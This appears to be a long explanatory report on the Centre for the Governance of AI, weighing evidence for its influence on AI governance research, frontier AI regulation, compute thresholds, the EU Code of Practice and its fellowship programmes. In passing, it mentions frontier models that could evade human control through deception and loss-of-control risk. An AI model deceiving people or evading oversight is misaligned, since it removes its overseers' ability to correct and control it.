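# The track record and influence of the Centre for the Governance of AI

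## What GovAI is and its part in founding AI governance as a field

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit institute that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence, and trains people to work on the question. AI governance is the study and design of the rules, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. GovAI grew out of a small group around the political scientist Allan Dafoe at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It now works mainly from London, with a growing presence in Washington. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, including visiting researchers, and spent $11.9 million that year.

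GovAI has dated its founding to both 2016 and 2018. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, counts from 2016 in the *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), while its website gives 2018. The earlier date refers to a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale, where Dafoe then taught. A sister group, the Governance of AI Program, followed at Oxford in 2017. The Oxford group began to call itself the Center for the Governance of AI in 2018, partly to signal its growth, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). It had five full-time researchers at the time, as well as a group of affiliates.

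In 2021 Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GovAI told its supporters that it left Oxford because the university would not allow a dual appointment, which GovAI needed to remain a university research centre. The staff had already been considering a nonprofit, which promised less administration, and most members of the network worked outside Oxford anyway. GovAI later reported that Garfinkel became acting director and Dafoe president. Even after leaving the university, GovAI relaunched from the same building as the Future of Humanity Institute.

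GovAI was not yet a separate legal entity. Its fiscal sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism and later Effective Ventures. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that takes legal responsibility for a project that has no charity of its own. The trustees of Effective Ventures had authority over GovAI, while GovAI's own advisory board could only make recommendations, according to GovAI's conflict of interest policy. GovAI left its sponsor in 2024 and set up an American charity with a British subsidiary, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). It therefore calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation, although it had left the university four years earlier. In April 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London.

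GovAI grew from about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 to 30 at the end of that year and 40 a year later, while its annual spending nearly doubled from $6.07 million. Any part it played in starting the field came earlier, when it was a handful of people inside another institute.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that a research institute has changed anything comes in very different strengths.

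- **Self-report.** GovAI, its staff, its alumni or its funders state that its work had an effect. Insiders often know things nobody else can see, such as private advice to an official. They also write annual reports partly for donors.
- **A documented link.** A record ties GovAI's work to an event, and a reader can check it: a government paper that cites a GovAI report, or a list of drafters with a GovAI researcher on it. Such a record establishes contact. It leaves open whether the contact mattered, since officials also cite papers to support what they had already decided, and scholars cite them for a convenient definition.
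- **Counterfactual influence.** This is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without GovAI.

Donors and critics both care about GovAI's counterfactual influence, but hardly anyone can measure it, because no one can observe what would have happened without the institute. Officials seldom record what they would have chosen on other advice. The people involved also held several posts at once, so they might have written much the same papers at Yale or DeepMind. Its donors would presumably have funded a similar group instead. Arguments about GovAI's influence therefore usually rest on plausibility, judged by how many others were working on the idea, how early GovAI took it up, and how closely the result follows GovAI's version.

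### The 2018 research agenda

GovAI's claim to have founded a field rests mainly on one research agenda. The institute's website says the agenda "helped define and shape the nascent field of AI governance". This is the institute's own assessment, which can be checked against what the agenda contained.

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) defined the field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". He distinguished it from AI safety, which deals with the technical question of how to build such systems, and said governance concerns the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use them. To motivate the subject, he imagined a leading laboratory concluding, a year later, that one big push would give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or strategy within 6 to 24 months. He asked what the laboratory, governments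 and the public should have ready by the time it reached that conclusion. He named four routes to catastrophe: totalitarian rule made robust by surveillance and lie detection, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and a gradual erosion of values as everyone adapts to competition.

Dafoe divided the work into three clusters and compared them to aspects of building a city. The *technical landscape*, which covers what AI could do, how soon, and in what order, is like the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* is like the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses, and *AI ideal governance* is like the master plan.

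One technical question was whether progress might come in a sudden jump across many abilities at once. Dafoe illustrated a possible mechanism with a toy function, f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z), in which the scarcest of three inputs sets the level of progress. If Y and Z are already at 1, X is the bottleneck, and raising it from 0 to 1 makes progress jump from 0 to 1. If only Z is at 1, Z is an overhang, such as computing power that has no effect until the other inputs catch up. The political questions came largely from the study of international relations. They included when a state would close off AI research or treat it as a matter of national security, what would set off a race between countries, whether it matters if the leader is far ahead, and how rivals could verify an agreement. On ideal governance, Dafoe asked whose values a global system should serve and what would reassure powerful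 parties enough to join it.

According to its table of contents, the document devotes about nineteen pages to the technical landscape, fourteen to politics and four to ideal governance. Public opinion and regulation share one subsection of a page or less, and no heading deals with discrimination, privacy or legal liability. Dafoe wrote that he concentrated on extreme risks because he was addressing people who prioritize them, including many in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. He also called the document "an introduction, not the introduction" and said he was not an authority on much of what it covered.

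The agenda also grew out of earlier work and discussion with others. Dafoe had presented a similar three-part scheme while still at Yale, in a talk whose abstract is available from CISAC, a security studies centre at Stanford, as *Governing the AI Revolution*. In the agenda he thanked nearly forty people, including Bostrom, Dario Amodei (who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic) and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (the foundation that became GovAI's largest funder). In an interview he gave while drafting it, 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said the document "systematizes the questions". That seems about right, since he was putting an existing conversation into a form that a newcomer could use.

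Later developments are harder to attribute to the agenda itself. GovAI's temporary website still linked to the agenda when GovAI left Oxford in 2021, three years after it was published. Open Philanthropy later gave GovAI about $2.5 million over two years for "building the field of AI governance research", so at least one major funder thought the field was still being built and that GovAI was helping to build it. But GovAI has since dropped the agenda's three clusters. Its website now groups its research under responsible development, international governance, compute governance (using computing power as a policy tool) and regulation, which took up at most a page of the 2018 agenda. The agenda probably did more to recruit people and give their work a common name than to determine what they worked on.

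### Cooperative AI

Dafoe's other attempt to start a field is easier to trace, and it led to funding. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research programme on how AI could help people, machines and organisations find arrangements that leave them jointly better off. It grouped the necessary abilities into four kinds: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. For example, a driver may be willing to let a self-driving car cut across the lane, but only if the car can credibly commit to moving on rather than staying there. Governments face the same difficulty in a pandemic, when they promise to share supplies and then come under pressure to hoard them. The paper also has a section on downsides, since the ability to make credible promises can also be used to make credible threats.

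In May 2021 a commentary in *Nature* announced a foundation for this work, the Cooperative AI Foundation. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, had committed $15 million, and the foundation's prospective trustees included Dafoe, Amodei and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In 2026 the foundation appointed its first chief executive and launched a $10 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA.

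On its page for *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, GovAI states that the paper "resulted in the creation" of the foundation. The sum, the sequence of events and Dafoe's seat on the board are all on record and support the link. The paper probably did lead to the foundation, but GovAI's share of the credit is smaller than its statement suggests, because Dafoe was the only one of the eight authors at GovAI and the other seven worked at DeepMind. In its published statement, the funder endorses the foundation's mission but does not mention the paper or GovAI. The same funder also supported GovAI's relaunch.

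Dafoe and colleagues scoped cooperative AI as a branch of AI research that draws mainly on multi-agent systems and game theory. By Dafoe's own division of labour, it is at least partly technical work. The episode is decent evidence that people at GovAI could launch a research community, but little evidence of who launched AI governance.

### Other lines of descent

Dafoe wrote in 2018 that scholarly attention to the AI revolution "remains negligible". This was fair for superintelligence and great-power rivalry, but several groups had been working for years on the effects of AI on courts, workplaces and civil rights.

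Lawyers and scholars of technology had worked on such questions the longest. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described a dilemma that still frames much regulation. Society can steer a technology early on but cannot yet foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are clear, the technology is hard to change. In 2016 the lawyer Matthew Scherer published a detailed proposal for regulating AI in the United States, with an agency to certify systems as safe and heavier liability for uncertified ones. This was AI governance in the ordinary sense, published two years before Dafoe's agenda, and it dealt with domestic regulation, to which the agenda gave little space.

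Computer scientists had meanwhile begun to study whether automated decisions treat people fairly. Their workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency started in 2014 and grew into a conference in February 2018, six months before version 1.0 of the agenda. The AI Now Institute opened at New York University in 2017 to study the social consequences of AI, including discrimination and the treatment of workers. In early 2017, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center joined the MIT Media Lab to run a programme on the ethics and governance of AI, supported by a dedicated fund. Institutions were therefore using the phrase "governance of AI" before Dafoe's group took its present name. GovAI also collaborated on a $250,000 grant from that fund.

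Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016, makes it hard to divide the field's history into separate lineages, because its researchers worked on present harms and long-term risk together. Dafoe's agenda cites a paper by two Cambridge scholars, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, on the danger of describing AI development as a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh later joined GovAI's board. If GovAI's founding is dated to 2016, it is as old as the Cambridge centre and a little older than AI Now, but if it is dated to 2018, GovAI came after all of these organisations.

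GovAI has a good claim to have organised one branch of AI governance, though not to have founded the whole field. That branch studies extreme risks from highly capable general AI and the politics among states and companies that might bring them about. Even there GovAI had predecessors. Dafoe referred his readers to two overviews, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and a set of web resources from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, and colleagues at Oxford had modelled an AI race in 2013. Dafoe's group added a political scientist's list of questions and a place where people could be paid to answer them. Without GovAI, Bostrom's institute, the same funders and most of those forty or so contributors would still have been there, so a similar branch would probably have formed, perhaps later and with less international relations in it. The website's claim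 would extend to the rest of the field only if the lawyers and fairness researchers had taken up Dafoe's questions, and the website gives no evidence that they did.

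## How its ideas on computing power and frontier AI reached policy

Dafoe's 2018 agenda spent a page at most on regulation. By 2023 GovAI researchers were publishing proposals detailed enough for a legislator to use, and two of their ideas have close counterparts in law. The first is that governments should regulate the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, as a separate class. The second is that they should use computing power, or compute, to determine which models belong to that class. Other people were promoting both ideas at the time, so assessing GovAI's influence requires comparing dates and checking how closely the laws follow its version.

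### The proposal to regulate frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) argued for special rules for frontier models. It defined these as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control through deception.

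The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" gave three reasons to regulate frontier AI models before anyone puts them to use. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them before release. Second, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. Third, models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted copies on several websites.

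The proposed regime had three parts. Experts from industry, academia and civil society would write safety standards. Developers would register with the government and report to it, so that regulators knew what companies were building. Governments would ensure compliance through measures ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licences. A licence to release a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. A licence to develop one would apply earlier, because someone could steal a model before its release. The paper reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that requiring it for the models of the day could be too burdensome.

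It also listed some initial standards. Developers should test a model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, base the terms of release on the assessed risk, and keep monitoring it after release. For example, a model that could help design vaccines but also predict vaccine-resistant pathogens might be released with strong safeguards, while one that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released.

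Four of the 24 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation, while eight listed an AI company or its research arm: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. Another had worked as a contractor for OpenAI. The paper states that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. The companies' involvement makes it harder to credit GovAI with whatever the paper achieved, since their staff could have promoted similar rules without GovAI. Licensing also already had prominent supporters, including Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, whom the paper quotes as wanting a licensing regime that took account of the compute behind a model.

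The term "frontier AI" spread quickly. A paper led by DeepMind's Toby Shevlane, with Garfinkel and Anderljung of GovAI among its co-authors, used and defined the term in May 2023, before the July paper did. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim credited researchers with coining the term and cited the July paper for its definition. Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in late July, and the British government held a summit on frontier AI that autumn. GovAI's *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites official British guidance that has "frontier AI" in its title.

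The British government, however, dropped danger from the definition. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, it defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and acknowledged that this included the models behind ChatGPT. Some of the people who wrote the July paper had preferred a definition of this kind, because it is hard to establish that a model is dangerous before deciding whether to regulate it. GovAI researchers and their colleagues at the companies clearly helped to popularise the term "frontier AI". The American order of 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation models" for much the same class, and the EU's AI Act used "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

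### Why compute is a usable lever

To supervise frontier models, a government needs something it can observe. Developers make AI from data, algorithms and compute, and anyone can easily copy data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that compute is easier to govern because of four properties.

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 leading chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling, and sits in a large industrial building.
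- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, whereas they have no comparable measure of talent.
- It comes from very few suppliers. A single company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

Sastry and colleagues described three ways governments could use compute to govern AI. They could monitor AI development by requiring reports of large training runs or keeping an international register of chips. They could influence how compute is allocated, for example by giving academics access or by slowing the overall pace of AI progress. They could also enforce rules through the hardware, perhaps by limiting how many chips can connect to one another or by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run.

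The 19 authors, four of them at GovAI and five at OpenAI, disagreed widely about which of these measures were desirable. They warned of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power, and recommended leaving small-scale computing alone. They acknowledged that detection would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many data centres.

In an October 2023 paper, Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of compute, as banks must verify theirs under "know your customer" rules, and report high-risk ones to the government. The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Providers already record chip-hours for billing and can convert these into a count of operations. They can also easily cut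 off access to rented chips, unlike access to exported ones.

Egan and Heim noted that Microsoft and researchers including Heim himself had already proposed the idea for the scheme. The American executive order of 30 October 2023 contained a similar duty for cloud providers, but Egan and Heim's paper came out the same month and is unlikely to have prompted it. If GovAI influenced the order, it was probably through Heim's earlier writing and conversations.

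### How a training-compute threshold works

A training-compute threshold attaches legal duties to models that took more than a set amount of computation to train. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. For language models there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For every token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about

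6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training a larger model, with 400 billion parameters, on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 used in the United States.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 5,300 chips would take about ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations, and longer in practice because chips do not sustain their rated speed. Assuming an optimistic rental price, they estimated that the final training run would cost $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

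The threshold is a total number of operations, though people often confuse this with speed. For example, the Associated Press report *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (O'Brien, 2024) described the US threshold as 10^26 operations per second.

### From paper to law

| Date | Event | Compute line |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China | None for training |
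| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues propose frontier regulation | 10^26 as an example |
| October 2023 | Egan and Heim propose customer checks for cloud providers | Government to set one |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, adopted in June 2024 | 10^25 |
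| February 2024 | Sastry and colleagues publish on compute governance | None proposed |
| 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 and the governor vetoes it | 10^26, plus a cost of $100 million |
| Mid-2024 | Heim and Koessler defend thresholds | Discuss both lines |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the executive order | |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | 10^26 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | 10^26 |

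The two papers that explain compute governance most fully came after both the American order and the EU agreement, so they cannot have caused either, though they may have influenced how officials understood or defended the rules. The July 2023 paper is more likely to have influenced the order. It appeared nearly four months earlier, and its appendix suggests that a regulator could cover any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 FLOP.

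The match is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Anderljung and colleagues revised their paper in November 2023, after the order, so the number in the revised version does not show which came first. Even if the paper had it first, the order's drafters could have chosen 10^26 independently. It was an obvious threshold for exempting every existing model while covering the next generation, because it is the first power of ten above the roughly 2×10^25 operations used to train GPT-4, the leading model of the time.

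Neither the order nor the AI Act cites a GovAI paper, though laws seldom cite research. Hooker (2024) observed in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller number.

The order required developers above the threshold to notify the government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. This matches the July paper's second building block, reporting to regulators, but the order did not require a licence. The EU went further by also requiring developers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Governments thus took up the milder parts of the GovAI proposal, which were also the parts most other participants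 could accept.

Lawmakers differed from GovAI's advice on which computation to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% and repeated measurement would be impractical. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, though that text was settled before their paper. California's SB 53, passed after the paper, also counts later training, but it drew more directly on the work of a group of experts whom the governor had convened after vetoing SB 1047.

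Britain, where GovAI has its headquarters, has legislated less on frontier AI. The government promised in July 2024 to seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

Some kind of compute threshold would probably have emerged without GovAI. The American government was already controlling chips in 2022, Tim Hwang had written about compute as a lever in 2018, and companies planned their training runs in FLOP. GovAI more likely contributed by having a detailed design ready when officials suddenly needed one, which may have made the rules come sooner or fit together better.

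### Does compute track risk?

Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm, was a co-author of the July 2023 paper. A year later she became the best-known critic of compute thresholds, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that better data and training methods were letting small models overtake large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which had 176 billion. She also argued that researchers were poor at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so nobody could know where to set the threshold. She recommended a threshold that moves each year with the distribution of new models, and an index of several measures in place of compute alone. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* made much the same case to policymakers.

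Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for. They agreed that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates only loosely with a model's prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk. But they argued that a regulator needs to know which models to look at before they exist, when developers can already calculate compute but nobody can test ability. They therefore proposed using compute as a first filter that triggers reporting and testing, and using the test results to determine which safeguards a model needs. The AI Act partly works this way, since a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk.

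The filter defence is a good answer when the duties are light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that registering a harmless model does almost no damage, while a ban on releasing certain models would need careful cost-benefit analysis. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also rejects using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The defence is less effective against the worry about dangerous models below the compute threshold, because the filter doesn't select them for testing. Heim and Koessler would leave some of those models to other laws.

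The problem grows as algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years, or four doublings, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using only about 6 × 10^23, well under the EU's threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested a threshold that falls over time.

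Yet a fixed threshold also catches more models as spending rises. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Overseeing that many models would be a lot of work for regulators, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Governments must lower it if they want to catch every model of a given ability, and raise it if they want to watch only the leaders. The European Commission has the power to do either. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

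Inference, the computation a model performs when it answers, has been a bigger problem for the original argument. Heim and Koessler expected that improvements after the main training run would not let a model skip several generations of scaling. Soon afterwards, companies began selling models that reason at length before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which GovAI also published, warns that a model below the threshold could become as powerful as those above it if its operator uses enough inference compute. This has limits, since a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. But a threshold that included inference would have to depend on how people use a model, which a developer cannot calculate before training.

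*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds the difficulty of distillation, in which a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get comparable abilities with much less compute. Proposals for checking cloud customers have the same weakness because they also used compute thresholds to decide whom to check, as Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* pointed out.

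Hooker was therefore right that a fixed compute threshold would become outdated, and GovAI largely concedes this in its later publications. But her critics are right that compute is still one of the few things a regulator can learn about a model before it is trained.

### Licences and open models

Licensing drew stronger opposition than reporting. Sastry and colleagues cite the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard among those who objected that licences could keep out competitors, concentrate power and invite regulatory capture. The July 2023 paper had listed these dangers, along with abuse by governments, and said a licensing regime should be designed to guard against them. It suggested that governments subsidise compliance for smaller organisations, involve a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and make former regulators wait before working for the companies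 they oversaw. Four American senators later proposed a framework that included licences for release and a compute threshold, but none of the laws in the table requires a licence to train or release a model.

The debate over open models was about whether developers should publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run and modify it. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at GovAI argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that the risks of releasing some future models' weights may outweigh the benefits, because a developer cannot take back published weights and users can strip out safeguards. They suggested other ways to get some of the benefits, such as giving researchers controlled access.

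Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied to this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the harm that an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. For most of the misuses they examined, they found too little research to assess this risk. Anderljung and colleagues had accepted the same test in principle, counting an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk. The two sides differed mainly over what to do while the evidence is missing. GovAI's researchers gave more weight to the irreversibility of release, while Kapoor's group gave more weight to the known benefits of openness for research and competition.

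The American government took a position closer to that of Kapoor's group. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency adopted the marginal-risk test and advised monitoring open models but not restricting them for now.

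## People, posts and money

GovAI also tries to influence AI policy through people. It trains researchers and policy staff, lends some of them to governments, and advises officials and companies directly. Many of its alumni now work on AI governance, but it is hard to tell how many would have done so anyway.

### How the programmes work

The largest programme is the Seasonal Fellowship, which runs for three months in London or Washington. Most fellows choose a research project, work on it under a supervisor, and attend seminars and Q&A sessions with experts. In 2026 GovAI added an "applied" track in London for people who want to work in areas such as communications, events or project management. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026) lists a salary of £12,000 for the three months. Candidates send a written application, and those who pass take a 20-minute abstract reasoning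 test. The next stages are a paid work test, an interview and reference checks.

Research Scholars stay for a year and have more freedom to choose what they do. GovAI had 15 of them in 2025. It lends some of them to a government department or an international body for part of the year. GovAI also runs a free twelve-week course, held after working hours, for people working in American government and think tanks. Its newest role gives would-be founders a year's salary and $150,000 from partner funders to start an organisation.

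### How much difference a fellowship makes

Applications have grown much faster than places.

| Year | Applications | Fellows | Fellows per 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 36 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 3.7 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 4.5 |

These figures come from GovAI's annual reports, except the number of fellows in 2023, which is inferred from GovAI's statement that 36 was a 50% increase. The director's note in the 2025 report gives 74 fellows for that year, while the main text gives 81. The success rates are also approximate, because people apply well in advance. Applications for summer 2027, for example, closed in November 2026.

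GovAI says that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, in temporary posts or working in other fields, including AI safety. Some of the jobs are at GovAI itself. Of the 36 people pictured in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), five are now on the institute's staff list, four of them as Research Scholars.

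An estimate of GovAI's effect has to exclude fellows who would have found such work without it. If the 60% rate holds for the 81 fellows of 2025, about 49 will be in the field a year later. If half of the 81 would have got there anyway, the fellowship added about 8 people. If only a fifth would have, it added about 32. At £12,000 each, the 81 fellows' salaries cost a little under £1 million, or about £120,000 per added person in the first case and £30,000 in the second, excluding staff and office costs.

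Many alumni would probably have reached similar positions without the fellowship. If all 18,000 applications in 2025 were for the 81 places, 0.45% succeeded, and people who can pass a selection that strict usually have other options. In GovAI's first full alumni survey, reported in 2024, respondents estimated on average that the fellowship had sped up their careers by one year and increased their impact by 50%. The one-year estimate suggests that they expected to reach much the same position a year later without it. The 50% estimate is harder to interpret, since few people can judge how much impact they would have had in a different career.

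A better test would compare the careers of applicants who narrowly won a place with those of applicants who narrowly missed one. GovAI could identify both groups from the work tests and interviews it gives finalists. The two groups should be about equally able, so most of the difference in their careers would be due to the fellowship. Many of those who missed out would join a similar programme instead. The comparison would then show what GovAI adds over the next-best fellowship, which is what a donor choosing between them needs to know.

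GovAI has built a database of what its alumni went on to do, and plans to use it to improve selection and career support. Its 2025 report does not compare alumni with rejected applicants. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside analysis of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 118 from GovAI, also leaves open how the two groups compare. Clay reports that several heads of fellowships badly wanted such a measure, which suggests they did not have one. Clay roughly estimates that 80% of the alumni still work in AI safety, but this figure covers all nine programmes and uses a looser definition than GovAI's 60%.

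Several programmes can easily take credit for the same career. About a fifth of the GovAI fellows in Clay's dataset had done at least one other fellowship, most often ERA, a similar programme. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* features a former fellow who later became a Research Scholar at GovAI and now works at Microsoft. GovAI's 2025 report also lists Microsoft among the places its scholars went, probably referring to the same person. Both programmes may have helped, but adding up their published successes would count that career twice.

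Even a fellow who would never have entered the field without GovAI may make little difference if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. GovAI says that expertise inside government is scarce, which would make each trained person more valuable. This claim was easier to believe when GovAI had 670 applicants a year. With 18,000, the field may be short of experienced people, or of public bodies with money to hire them, more than of willing people.

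### A seat at the drafting of the EU's code

The best-documented post held by a GovAI staff member was Markus Anderljung's role in writing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, when he was GovAI's head of policy and research. The AI Act gives developers broad duties, and the Code sets out practical ways to meet them. The EU's AI Office appointed a group of independent experts to draft the Code. In their letter presenting the first draft, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues list Anderljung as one of thirteen chairs and vice-chairs.

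Three of the four working groups, including Anderljung's, produced the Code's chapter on safety and security, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide. The chapter asks developers of the most capable models to adopt a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. It also asks them to assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, give the AI Office a report on each model, and notify it of serious incidents.

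The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, but they could not change the Act and had to take account of about 1,000 participants, including representatives of EU governments, according to the European Commission (2025). The final version appeared in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as voluntary and says that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed it as adequate. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026.

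Without Anderljung, someone else would have had the seat, quite possibly someone with similar views. Three of the other seven vice-chairs appear as co-authors in GovAI's publication lists for 2024 and 2025. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, had also co-written the reply to GovAI's position on open models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, before the drafting began, leading companies had promised to write safety frameworks, so the Code would probably have included such frameworks under any group of experts. Anderljung is more likely to have influenced the details, but the drafters published their text jointly, without showing who wrote what.

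The role still gave GovAI real influence and valuable expertise. In 2026 the institute planned research on how companies can comply with the new rules in the EU, California and New York. Other GovAI staff have advised the Commission's research service on which models and companies the Act covers.

### Secondments and advice

Almost all the evidence on secondments and private advice comes from GovAI itself. It reports that staff worked in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024 and 2025, and in the UK AI Security Institute in 2024. Two more went to the strategic foresight unit of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets many policy standards. Anderljung had earlier worked in the British Cabinet Office as an AI policy specialist. GovAI's reports do not name the recent secondees or describe their work, so outsiders cannot connect them to any decision.

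One public result of the OECD relationship is a survey of expert views on thresholds for advanced AI, which GovAI's Jonas Freund led with the OECD. The experts generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set the thresholds together. The survey shows a working relationship, but not that any government used the findings.

GovAI has also given some leading AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, but it does not say which companies or what they changed. In November 2024, GovAI and the AI Security Institute held a conference on the frameworks, where about 100 people from companies, universities and civil society discussed 51 papers. GovAI researchers have also published a rubric for grading the frameworks and publicly criticised clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a comparable model. If a company later dropped such a clause and cited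 GovAI, that would be much better evidence of its influence than a general statement that GovAI gave advice.

### Alumni in senior posts

GovAI's *Team* page lists several former colleagues who now hold important jobs. Dafoe is senior director of frontier strategy and governance at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI before working at OpenAI, is chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Heim, the compute researcher, is now at RAND and remains an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

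The careers of Dafoe and Leung are better evidence of GovAI's connections than of its training, because they built the institute rather than coming up through its fellowships. Leung's time at OpenAI may also have mattered more to the British government than the earlier role at GovAI. Still, GovAI is unusually close to the AI Security Institute. Apart from Leung, the two organisations have shared staff, papers and a conference, and the British institute has hired GovAI alumni and proposed projects for GovAI fellows. Its staff would therefore almost certainly consider GovAI's ideas. But the influence can also run the other way, because an institute that works so closely with a government body learns what that body wants to hear about.

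### Money and oversight

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, about 60% of it on staff, including the fellows. Another 20% went on premises and equipment, partly to fit out the new London office, and the rest went on other running costs. GovAI's annual reports list its main donors but not how much each gave. Some of the amounts are available from the funders.

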